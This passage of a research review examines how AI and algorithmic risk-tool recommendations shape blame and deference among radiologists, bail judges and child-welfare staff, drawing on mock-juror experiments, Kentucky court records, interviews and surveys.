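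Jurors judge missed findings harshly even when no AI was involved. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors can see an abnormality for themselves once someone points it out, and struggle to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. A correct AI warning probably makes the bias worse, because the patient's lawyer can then show that the finding was detectable at the time and that the radiologist had a reason to look again.

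For a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, the question is how often it would catch the bleeds that its radiologists miss. Suppose it flagged a share s of the bleeds that they still failed to report. The average chance that a juror would side with the patient over a missed bleed would then be:

s × 72.9 + (1 − s) × 50.0

This equals the 56.3 percent for a radiologist without AI when s is about 0.28. If the system flagged more than 28 percent of the bleeds that radiologists went on to miss, having it would make each missed bleed harder to defend, and more so as that share rose.

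Radiologists should also miss fewer bleeds with AI. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10 bleeds, and jurors side with 56.3 percent of the patients, or 5.6 on average. With AI, she catches three of the 10. Of the seven she still misses, the AI flagged three and missed four. Jurors would side with about 2.2 patients in the first group and 2.0 in the second, for a total of 4.2. She would be more likely to lose the average case, but she would lose fewer cases overall.

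### Why the percentages do not give a threshold for deferring

The threshold for deferring, O ÷ (O + F), depends on the blame for harm after overriding advice (O) and after following it (F). Using 72.9 percent for O and 50.0 percent for F would give a meaningless threshold of 59 percent, because the AI gave opposite advice in the two versions. The percentages have a true zero, unlike ratings of reasonableness, but that doesn't fix this problem.

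When the AI flags a bleed, the radiologist can follow it by reporting a bleed or override it by reporting none. The measured blame for overriding a correct flag is 72.9. Following a wrong flag produces a false alarm, which Bernstein and colleagues didn't ask jurors to judge. The figure of 50.0 is the blame for accepting a wrong all-clear. To calculate a threshold for all-clears, we would also need the blame for the false alarm that results from overriding a correct all-clear.

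A false alarm could seriously harm the patient in this story if the stroke was caused by a clot, because a doctor who believed there was bleeding would withhold the drug used to dissolve it. But the radiologist could say that she had been cautious, so suppose that 10 percent of jurors would side with a patient harmed by a false alarm, whatever the AI had recommended. She would then dismiss a flag only if she was at least 88 percent sure that it was wrong (72.9 ÷ 82.9), but she would reject an all-clear if she saw at least a 17 percent chance that it was wrong (10 ÷ 60).

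Most of the asymmetry in these thresholds would exist without the AI. A radiologist working alone, with the same fear of false alarms and missed bleeds, would report a bleed if she put its chance above 10 ÷ 66.3, or about 15 percent. Her cut-off would be 12 percent after a flag and 17 percent after an all-clear. If 40 percent of jurors faulted a false alarm, the three cut-offs would be 42 percent alone, 35 percent after a flag, and 44 percent after an all-clear. The AI's advice would still change her estimate of the chance of a bleed, but fear of the jury would add only a modest incentive to follow it. The size of that incentive depends on how often jurors blame doctors for false alarms, which nobody has measured.

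Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to do it, and that patients suffer needless tests and anxiety as a result. His description fits cases where AI flags a problem but not cases where it gives an all-clear, since a radiologist who wrongly overrides an all-clear has usually only ordered an extra test. He also infers what radiologists do from what jurors think, which is all that mock-jury experiments measure. A radiologist who doesn't know how jurors think, or who cares more about the patient than about being sued, may behave differently.

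### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

In the brain-bleed story, half of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when they also learned the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its all-clears that turn out to be wrong. Participants who learned about errors were also more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

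Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes. This works for the radiologist who contradicted the AI, because a sensible doctor sometimes ignores a system that often raises false alarms. It works less well for the radiologist who agreed with the AI, since a low error rate is a better defense in that case. If the AI's all-clears are almost always right, relying on one looks reasonable, and a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed was probably hard to see.

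The same system can support both defenses, because the two rates depend on how rare the abnormality is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 49 of the 980 normal scans. It is right about 949 scans, or about 95 percent. But 49 of its 67 flags are wrong, which is a false discovery rate of 73 percent. Only two of the 933 scans it clears show a bleed, which is a false omission rate of about 0.2 percent. A radiologist who ignored a flag can tell jurors that most flags are false, and one who accepted an all-clear can tell them that all-clears are nearly always right.

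The patient's lawyer could cite other accurate figures from the same data, such as that the system catches 90 percent of bleeds, which might make a radiologist who ignored a flag look reckless. Bernstein and colleagues tested rates that the radiologist's lawyers might present. Jurors in a trial would probably hear both kinds of figures, and nobody has tested how they would combine them.

### Reading the scan twice

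Bernstein and colleagues followed this with an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, on whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, that the radiologist had nevertheless reported no bleeding, and that the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a drug that made the bleeding worse. In the single-reading version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-reading version, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result, and concluded both times that there was no bleeding.

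After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75 percent) sided with the patient. After a double reading, 74 of 140 (53 percent) did, and a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments. The first figure is close to the 72.9 percent from the earlier brain-bleed story, which makes the override penalty more credible. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second is close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist without AI. Reading the scan twice may therefore remove the whole penalty, but this comparison is between different experiments, because the second one had no version without AI.

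Double reading may have helped the radiologist because jurors took the first reading as proof of an independent judgment, or because two readings looked more careful than one. Jurors could instead have been harsher on a radiologist who had two chances to see the bleed and still missed it after a warning. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test the reasons, and they changed two things at once, the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's advice. Their preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, accordingly says that the penalty shrinks when radiologists read images twice, "or at least" when they give an interpretation before using AI.

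If the order is what matters, a radiologist could easily gain the protection by recording an opinion before opening the AI's result, and so could a judge or a caseworker. But the record can also harm the person who made it. A radiologist might see a bleed on the first reading and then drop the finding after the AI's all-clear. The file would show that she had been right until she deferred, which would give the patient's lawyer strong evidence that she had abdicated her judgment. The experiment covered only a radiologist who was wrong both before and after seeing correct advice. According to AJMC, nobody yet knows whether double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

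### From a vignette to a verdict

Participants in these studies read about a page and answer alone, whereas jurors in an American malpractice trial hear medical experts from each side disagree about what a reasonable doctor would have done with the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors may tend to side with the experts who favor AI, or that the opposing testimony may cancel out. The error-rate result suggests that testimony could matter a great deal, since one statistic lowered support for the patient from a half to a third, about as much as the AI's correct warning had raised it.

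Judges also decide some cases before jurors hear them. If the doctor clearly gave standard treatment, a judge can rule for her without a trial, and a doctor can often defend a practice that only a respectable minority of the profession follows. In the cancer story, mock jurors in 2020 rated the doctor's decision to reject the AI's unusual dose and give the usual one second from the bottom, but an actual jury might never get to consider it. In her case, Price and colleagues' reading of the law may predict outcomes better than the survey. A judge would be more likely to leave the missed brain bleed to the jury, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether a careful radiologist would have seen it.

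When a case reaches a jury, deliberation can enlarge small differences in how individual jurors lean. Suppose, for example, that twelve jurors always adopted the view that most of them held at the start, and that ties went either way equally often. If individual jurors sided with the patient at the rates in the brain-bleed story, the patient would win about 50 percent of trials when the AI had also missed the bleed, 67 percent when there was no AI, and 95 percent when the AI had found it. The shielding effect would grow from 6 percentage points to 17, and the override penalty from 17 to 28. Many real juries, however, need unanimity or a large majority, and a determined minority can change the verdict or prevent one.

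Most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury. Settlements still depend on what the parties expect a jury to do, so an AI warning that a doctor didn't act on could raise the price of a settlement even if no juror hears about it. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University and one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that such findings could help hospitals decide whether to settle a case, buy an AI product or make doctors follow a particular workflow.

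The mock jurors also judge a decision after the harm has occurred, but a doctor has to make it beforehand. Tobia and colleagues separate the chance of liability once harm has occurred from the chance of harm itself. A doctor who is very confident that the AI's standard advice would injure her patient should reject it even if jurors would forgive her for accepting it, since a patient who isn't harmed has little reason to sue. So a small or moderate incentive to defer need not change many decisions. It matters in close cases, where the doctor thinks both options are about equally likely to go wrong.

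Doctors may feel that incentive without thinking about a jury. Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice norms to reach doctors mostly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' rules. A hospital that read the cancer studies might require a written reason for rejecting standard advice, which would make overriding the AI more work. One that read the radiology studies might require a first reading without AI, which would make overriding the AI easier to defend.

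## Court records: how judges decide when a recommendation covers them

Unlike mock-juror studies, in which people judge fictional doctors after a fictional harm, court records show how real judges acted before any harm occurred, when a release that went wrong could have damaged their careers. But the records only show what judges decided, so researchers have to infer whether fear of blame influenced those decisions.

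Courts that adopt a risk tool usually get predictions and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges had predictions for years before the legislature added recommendations, and Albright used this to estimate the effect of the recommendations alone.

### Bail by telephone

Kentucky judges usually set initial bail without seeing the defendant. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge, who decides in a few minutes.

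The score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points, one without a verified local address got 2, and one with a prior felony conviction got 1. Officers told judges only whether the defendant fell in the low band (0 to 5 points), the moderate band (6 to 13) or the high band (14 to 24).

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, introduced the recommendation of lenient bail for the low and moderate bands only. The state passed the law in response to a decade of growth in the number of people it locked up. The law left the checklist and the bands unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

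The legislature was asking for much more leniency than judges had shown. About 90 percent of cases fell in the low or moderate band, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases before the law. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

Albright studied first bail decisions from March 18, 2011, to June 30, 2013, a period when the formula didn't change. She describes about 131,000 cases, although the table with her main estimate lists 142,466. One of the law's roughly 110 sections told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. She left those offenses out because the change would have affected which defendants reached a judge.

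### Before and after the law

One way to estimate the effect is to see how much more often judges granted lenient bail in the low and moderate bands after the law, and subtract any change in the high band:

effect = change for low and moderate bands − change for high band

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that made judges more lenient or strict towards everyone in June 2011. Lenient bail rose sharply in the low and moderate bands as soon as the law took effect, with no similar rise in the high band. After allowing for the charge, the county, the judge and the defendant's record, Albright estimates a rise of about 16 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of about 50 percent.

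Judges also don't seem to have taken the lack of a recommendation as a warning, since they treated high-risk defendants much as before. This is encouraging for McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal that a tool should sometimes answer "don't know".

Albright also compares defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points got a recommendation and one with 14 didn't, although their records were nearly the same. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it.

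Part of that gap, 6.5 percentage points, existed before the law. Judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and about 60 percent of defendants just above the line had a prior felony conviction, compared with 40 percent just below. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

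### Judges who had not used the scores

House Bill 463 also made it mandatory to discuss the risk band on the phone, which had been optional. This complicates these estimates, since some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing the band for the first time.

Albright estimated how often judges were already using the label before the law by looking at the line between the low and moderate bands, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. After the law, defendants just below the line received lenient bail 9.9 percentage points more often than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 points. If the label influences every judge who hears it equally, judges were already using it in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

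In the other 20 percent, the law introduced the label as well as the recommendation, so the estimate at the moderate-high cut-off needs a correction:

effect of recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"

The label's effect is at most about 8.1 points, because 80 percent of it can't exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

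The lower figure depends heavily on the estimate that judges used the label in 80 percent of cases. That estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law. If the earlier gap between low and moderate had been 5 points instead of 7.9, the share would have been about half, and by the same calculation the recommendation's effect could have been anywhere from zero to the full 6.2 points.

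A simpler check gives more reason to believe the effect is real. Misdemeanor defendants with a score of zero make up 7 percent of the cases. Judges can see without a score that these people are low risk, so they should learn nothing new from the label. Lenient bail still rose about 15 points in this group, from 66 percent. The official label might have given judges some protection, so part of the rise could be due to the label instead of the recommendation. But new information about the defendants is a poor explanation for either effect.

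| Comparison | Rise in lenient bail (percentage points) | Rate used as the baseline | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate bands against high band | about 16 | 31% | about 50% |
| Just below the cut-off against just above | 6.2 | 16% | about 40% |
| The same, corrected for judges who had not used the scores | 4.6 to 6.2 | 16% | 30 to 40% |
| Misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors | about 15 | 66% | 22% |

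The relative increases can mislead, because a small rise looks large where lenient bail was rare. Among defendants with 13 points, lenient bail rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18 percent, an increase of more than half. Among those with no points, it rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60 percent, an increase of a quarter. But judges changed their decisions most often for the safest defendants. They dropped the money requirement in about 37 percent of the no-point cases where they would otherwise have imposed one, compared with about 12 percent of such cases with 13 points.

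Earlier versions of the study give different headline figures. Albright's March 2024 abstract reports a 50 percent increase for marginal cases and attributes it to "reputational cover". McKay's article from January 2025 repeats the 50 percent figure for defendants just below the cut-off. The April 2025 version estimates a 50 percent increase for the low and moderate bands as a whole and 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases.

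### Whether cover explains the change

Albright's data can't confirm that judges became more lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame. They contain no complaints, news stories or election results, and they don't show what judges and officers discussed on the phone. Her model assumes that judges care only about their reputations, so its fit with the data doesn't show that they do. Several other explanations predict the same rise in lenient bail.

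The recommendation may still have given judges new information, even if they already knew the risk band. Albright points out that the bands rank defendants but don't give the actual chance of misconduct. A judge who had guessed that "moderate" meant a 30 percent chance could have taken the legislature's recommendation as a sign that the chance was lower, and become more lenient for reasons unrelated to her reputation. This explanation fails for misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, since few judges would have thought them dangerous.

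Judges may also have followed the recommendation because a legislature had made it. But the 16-point increase raised the share of defendants given lenient bail only from 31 to 47 percent, so judges still required money from about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended leniency. This is a problem for both the obedience and the cover explanations. If the recommendation let judges pass most of the blame to the legislature, we would expect them to follow it more often. Their behavior would make sense if it removed only a little of the blame.

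A study of immigration detention has the same problem. Albright reports that Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fell by 50 percent after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. This fits the cover explanation, as does the finding that decisions became more lenient after Kentucky added release recommendations. But the ICE tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the recommendations alone. ICE officers could also have taken the change as an instruction from their superiors to detain more people.

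Sentencing guidelines provide an older comparison. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that miscalculated sentence recommendations, whether too high or too low, still affected the sentences judges gave. No legislature had chosen those numbers, but the judges presumably thought they were official, so the result can't separate respect for the guidelines from a wish for cover.

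Another possibility is that the law made agreeing with the recommendation the default, which people tend to choose because it requires nothing more of them. After June 2011, a judge had to give a reason to set money bail for a low-risk defendant, but not to follow the recommendation. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, but even a slight inconvenience could matter in a routine call that lasts a few minutes. Having to state a reason might also make a judge notice that she doesn't have a good one.

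This explanation fits the safest defendants especially well. Before the law took effect, judges required money from a third of the misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors. A judge who thinks only about blame would rarely do that. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she counts a detention as a loss of 4 points and a visible error as a loss of 12, and that the defendant has a 2 percent chance of misconduct. Lenient bail has an expected loss of 0.02 × 12, or 0.24. Harsh bail has a smaller expected loss only if the defendant has less than a 6 percent chance of staying in jail because he can't pay. Some judges may have been that sure defendants could pay. Others probably required the customary amount for the charge until the law gave them a reason to stop.

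Kentucky's records are therefore good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds little or nothing to the prediction, but much weaker evidence that concern about blame was the reason. A better test would give judges the same tool under the same law and vary how much they have to fear from a mistake.

### Judges who reject a warning

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city, using records of 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool there recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants and release for the rest, whereas Kentucky's law never recommended detention.

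Judges there overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. A judge ruled by fear of blame would do the opposite, overriding recommendations to release more often than recommendations to detain. The judges took a risk when they released defendants against the tool's advice, because those defendants were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than defendants released on its advice.

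These judges may still have feared blame, for two reasons. First, the law in this city directs judges to release most defendants, so a judge may feel she has more to explain when she holds someone. Second, Angelova and colleagues count defendants who paid money bail as released. A judge who required bail could say she had been strict, even though the study counts her decision as an override once the defendant paid.

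The tool's warnings made some difference. At the threshold where its advice changed from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. The risk score that judges saw also rose there, from 5 to 6 on a six-point scale, so the fall combines the effects of the higher score and the recommendation.

Pretrial officers in the city could propose overriding the tool, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, and nearly always proposed detention. They might have known about dangers that the tool couldn't measure. But detention was also the option where a mistake would go unnoticed.

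To see whether judges' overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the judge had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. They couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

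On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. This suggests that fear of a penalty for overriding the tool did little to deter them. If it had deterred them more, they would have overridden the tool only when they were very sure, and should usually have been right. But judges might have been very sure and usually mistaken, in which case the penalty could have prevented some even worse overrides that don't appear in the data.

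Among defendants with similar scores, the less accurate judges also required money bail more often than the others, by 9.9 points, and they did particularly badly when they used it. Money bail could appeal to a judge who is worried about blame, but Angelova and colleagues offer a different explanation. The tool's report didn't include defendants' finances, so judges who misjudged what people could afford may have jailed harmless people and released dangerous ones. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones put more weight on defendants' finances, mental health and substance abuse.

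A judge can also be right to override a risk score for reasons the score doesn't include. As Angelova and colleagues note, sentencing judges may pursue several aims, whereas bail judges in the city they studied may consider only the risk of misconduct. Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk scores in Virginia sentencing as evidence that officials respond to an algorithm differently depending on a defendant's age. A judge may think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence because of his youth, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. If she overrides a high score for this reason, she gives up whatever protection the score offered, but she hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

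### When more people are watching

Elections come closer to the test Kentucky couldn't provide, because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the tool or the law. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by the same three economists, compared judges who were up for re-election with judges who weren't. Its online appendix covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges from November 2016 to July 2019, and 17 of the judges faced re-election in 2017.

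Over the whole period, the two groups treated the tool almost identically. Both went against its advice in 23 percent of cases, and they released 68 and 67 percent, respectively, of the defendants it recommended detaining. But just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and they went back to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and rearrest changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have prevented little harm.

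None of the other explanations for Kentucky can easily account for this. The tool didn't become more accurate for a few months, the law didn't change, and explaining an override took no more effort than before. Judges seem to have become more cautious because they were about to face voters. It is less clear that they were responding to the tool's advice. A candidate who wants to look tough on crime might jail more high-risk defendants even if no algorithm had flagged them. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare these judges with others who faced a similar election without a tool. The result also comes from only 17 judges in one election.

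Angelova and colleagues also studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower. The drop was mostly among low-risk defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. If a recommendation to release reliably protected judges from blame, they should have valued it most after such a case, but they rejected it more often than usual.

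Albright suggests that these judges may have expected more public scrutiny after a violent crime. Angelova and colleagues think that they overreacted to a vivid event that had almost no bearing on the next defendant, and the details fit that explanation better. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, when the public would probably still have remembered a murder. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants, which suggests that judges saw a resemblance between the next defendant and the last one. The less accurate judges accounted for the whole reaction, although public scrutiny should have worried the more accurate judges too.

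Outside the legal system, Almog and colleagues (2024) studied tennis umpires in *AI oversight and human mistakes*. In top-level matches, a camera system can overrule an umpire's call in front of the crowd. According to Albright's summary, mistakes become worse for the people who make them when an AI can publicly overrule their decisions. Umpires make their calls before they learn what the system detected, so they can't defer to it or use it as an excuse. No legislature recommends calls to them either, so the rival explanations for Kentucky mostly don't apply.

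The harm to umpires could still be hurt pride instead of blame from other people. An umpire also differs from a bail judge in a way that matters for deference, because the umpire can't protect herself by always making the cautious call. The cameras can expose a ball wrongly called out as easily as one wrongly called in.

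## Interviews, surveys and the rules on overriding

Interviewers can ask judges directly about motives that researchers can only guess at from court records, but a judge who follows a score to protect her career has good reason not to say so.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who ran pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges feared visible errors. One said the "worst nightmare" was releasing someone on a low bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county talked about a newspaper rule, which meant not wanting to appear in tomorrow's paper because of today's decision. Esthappan found no similar public pressure on judges who jailed low-risk defendants.

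### When a score is worth citing

Judges usually opened the hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. They then cited the score when it helped them politically. When it didn't, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and briefly gave their own view of the case. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted he sometimes used the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do." If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall would say that the law and the score guided him, and set a bond instead.

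Hall was using the score as cover for leniency. Esthappan concludes that judges mostly cite scores to justify punitive decisions, but in the most detailed example of a harsh decision, the judge argues against the score. A public defender asked for a defendant's release, citing the defendant's low score. The judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, interrupted to order detention and said that the defendant's high-capacity gun magazine outweighed the score. Since judges are not penalized politically for harshness, as Esthappan notes, a score is most useful to a judge who wants to release someone over an objection and can point to a low score.

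Hall's admission shows that he wanted cover from blame, but he may have settled on a bond before he looked at the score. In that case the score would have changed only what he told the victim. Esthappan acknowledges that interviews can't show how judges' use of scores affects their decisions, and suggests studying courtroom transcripts instead.

Other judges gave reasons for using the score that had nothing to do with blame. One found it most useful when he had no time to read the file before court. Another advised colleagues to trust it when they were inclined to release someone, saying it was more accurate than their gut.

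### A label that nobody could cite

Pennsylvania's courts began using a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 of the state's judges, as well as probation officers and staff of the commission that built the tool. Only two judges regularly looked at the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One judge did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

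The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18, but judges never see it. In response to more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile, the commission removed the most controversial features. Judges now see only a small text box on the sentencing form, which reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between. The first label is a suggestion that the judge order a background report before sentencing.

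Pruss attributes the judges' indifference to their habits about ordering reports, the commission's changes to the tool, and poor communication with judges. Most of the judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, so they weren't refusing guidance in general.

The Pennsylvania judges may also have ignored their tool because it gave them little protection from blame. Its label was the same for the safest defendants and the most dangerous, so a judge couldn't tell a reporter that the tool had rated a defendant low risk. Judges were also unlikely to face criticism for ignoring a text box that many of them didn't know existed. In the courts Esthappan studied, by contrast, a pretrial officer presented the score at the hearing, so everyone there could compare it with the ruling. The Pennsylvania judges' neglect of their tool is therefore weak evidence against the idea that officials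 want protection from blame.

### What people say about themselves and about others

Nine of the judges told Pruss, without her asking, that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, but none thought this was true of themselves. People may find it easier to attribute an unflattering motive to their colleagues than to admit it in themselves. The school therapist whom Albright cites, quoted by Dhruv Khullar in 2023, was also talking about people in general. He doubted that anyone could let a student go who had been rated high risk, which was as much a prediction about others as an account of his own practice.

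Officials' denials that they want cover are therefore weak evidence. When they say that their colleagues want it, they may be describing themselves, repeating a common suspicion, or reporting something they have seen. Hall's admission is more convincing because it reflects badly on him, but it doesn't show how common the motive is.

The judges who agree to interviews may also differ from those who refuse. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, who she thinks probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. Esthappan interviewed 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts, a high share for such a study.

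Surveys can reach more people than interviews. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent usually followed the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores. Those judges may have been deferring to the tool, or they may have thought a score was too high and still agreed with the recommendation that came with it. The figures don't show why anyone followed the advice.

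### Radiologists and the fear of a lawsuit

Radiologists have a more concrete fear, because patients can sue them. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a national practice that reads scans remotely. All of them had access to an AI tool that flags bleeding in the brain. Their answers included:

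| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 33 (50.8%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (30.8%) |
| I look less carefully at a scan the AI has cleared | 4 (6.2%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |

Only two radiologists said they trusted the AI when it contradicted them, so at least 19 of the 21 who felt legally vulnerable about overriding it did not report trusting its advice. For these radiologists, nearly a third of the sample, fear of blame may conflict with the wish to be right.

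The radiologists' answers don't show which one influences them more. Del Gaizo and colleagues asked about attitudes, and didn't check whether anyone had changed a report to match the AI. They also didn't ask whether radiologists felt protected when they followed it, so the survey covers only the fear of an override penalty. That fear is reasonable, given how harshly mock jurors judged a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI.

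Five radiologists raised legal worries in written comments, and one wrote that the AI could "frame" them. Some were concerned about AI results that appeared after they had signed the report. A late warning could look in the file like one the radiologist had ignored, much as the Milwaukee prosecutor seemed to have dismissed an assessment that nobody had uploaded.

*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites an earlier survey of European Society of Radiology members in which 41 percent of respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent expected them to share it with the manufacturer.

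Parikh and Lexa also report that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with an AI's false alarm. Writing these explanations slows them down and causes resentment. Parikh and Lexa don't describe radiologists writing similar explanations when they agree with the AI.

### What it costs to override

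Many institutions make this kind of explanation compulsory. Suppose that an official must justify every override, and that this costs her as much as c points of blame. The threshold for deferring, O ÷ (O + F), then rises, and she follows the advice when p, her estimate of the chance that it is wrong, meets this condition:

p < (O + c) ÷ (O + F)

If O (blame after overriding) is 3 and F (blame after following) is 2, a c of 0.5 raises her threshold from 60 to 70 percent. c applies to every override, including those that turn out well.

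But a written reason can also help her afterwards. If it persuades critics that she thought carefully, and so cuts O from 3 to 2, the threshold is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5 percent, close to where it started. The rule's effect depends on how much trouble it causes her and how well her reasons persuade critics after a bad outcome.

In Kentucky, overriding the scores took little effort because judges only had to state a reason by phone. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how the state's judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. It also quoted law professor Megan Stevenson, who had found that judges were returning to their earlier habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the law's initial benefit had disappeared.

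Albright's data end in June 2013, so they miss much of this decline. The decline doesn't fit easily with the theory that judges became lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame, since the law was still in force and judges could still have cited it. They may have learned that it protected them less than they had hoped. Or they may have treated the recommendation as an instruction at first, and stopped when nobody enforced it.

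Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, checked overrides more closely. Its child-welfare staff use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20, to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The first version, which the county used from 2016 to 2018, marked the highest-risk reports as "mandatory screen-ins", meaning staff should investigate them, but supervisors could still decline to do so. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), "overrides are documented and reviewed."

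In the same document, the county answers the question of whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". It says that supervisors have full discretion and that they investigated only 63 percent of the "mandatory" reports in the tool's first full year. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a figure of 61 percent for December 2016 to November 2018.

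Supervisors who dismissed nearly four in ten warnings weren't too frightened to override the tool. But they may have opened some investigations they thought unnecessary, and the percentages can't show how many. Supervisors also investigated about 30 percent of the reports with the lowest scores, but the FAQ describes documentation and review only for those who rejected a warning. The extra scrutiny therefore fell on the people who already had the most to fear, since a child might come to harm after they declined to investigate.

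The county has since added a default against investigating. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software now preselects an investigation if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, and no investigation if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either choice. The second default gives a supervisor who dismisses a low-scoring report some official support if the decision turns out badly.

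The county also summarizes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues with call screeners, the staff who take the reports. Some said they felt pressure to follow the tool, while others were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. Either reaction could lead screeners to follow the tool, but only the pressure suggests a fear of blame.

There is also evidence that screeners didn't defer blindly. In the tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The staff were evidently using other information about the families and at least sometimes trusted it over the score.

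Ohio's child-welfare system has a more formal procedure. According to the instructions for Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, a caseworker can view a family's calculated risk level there but can't edit it. To override it, she selects "Yes", chooses a reason, and must "document in the narrative field the reasons" for any mandatory override. An override on this screen moves the family to the "intensive" level, so she has to explain why a case needs more attention than the score suggests. The instructions don't require a caseworker who accepts the calculated level to give reasons.

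### Putting the burden on those who follow

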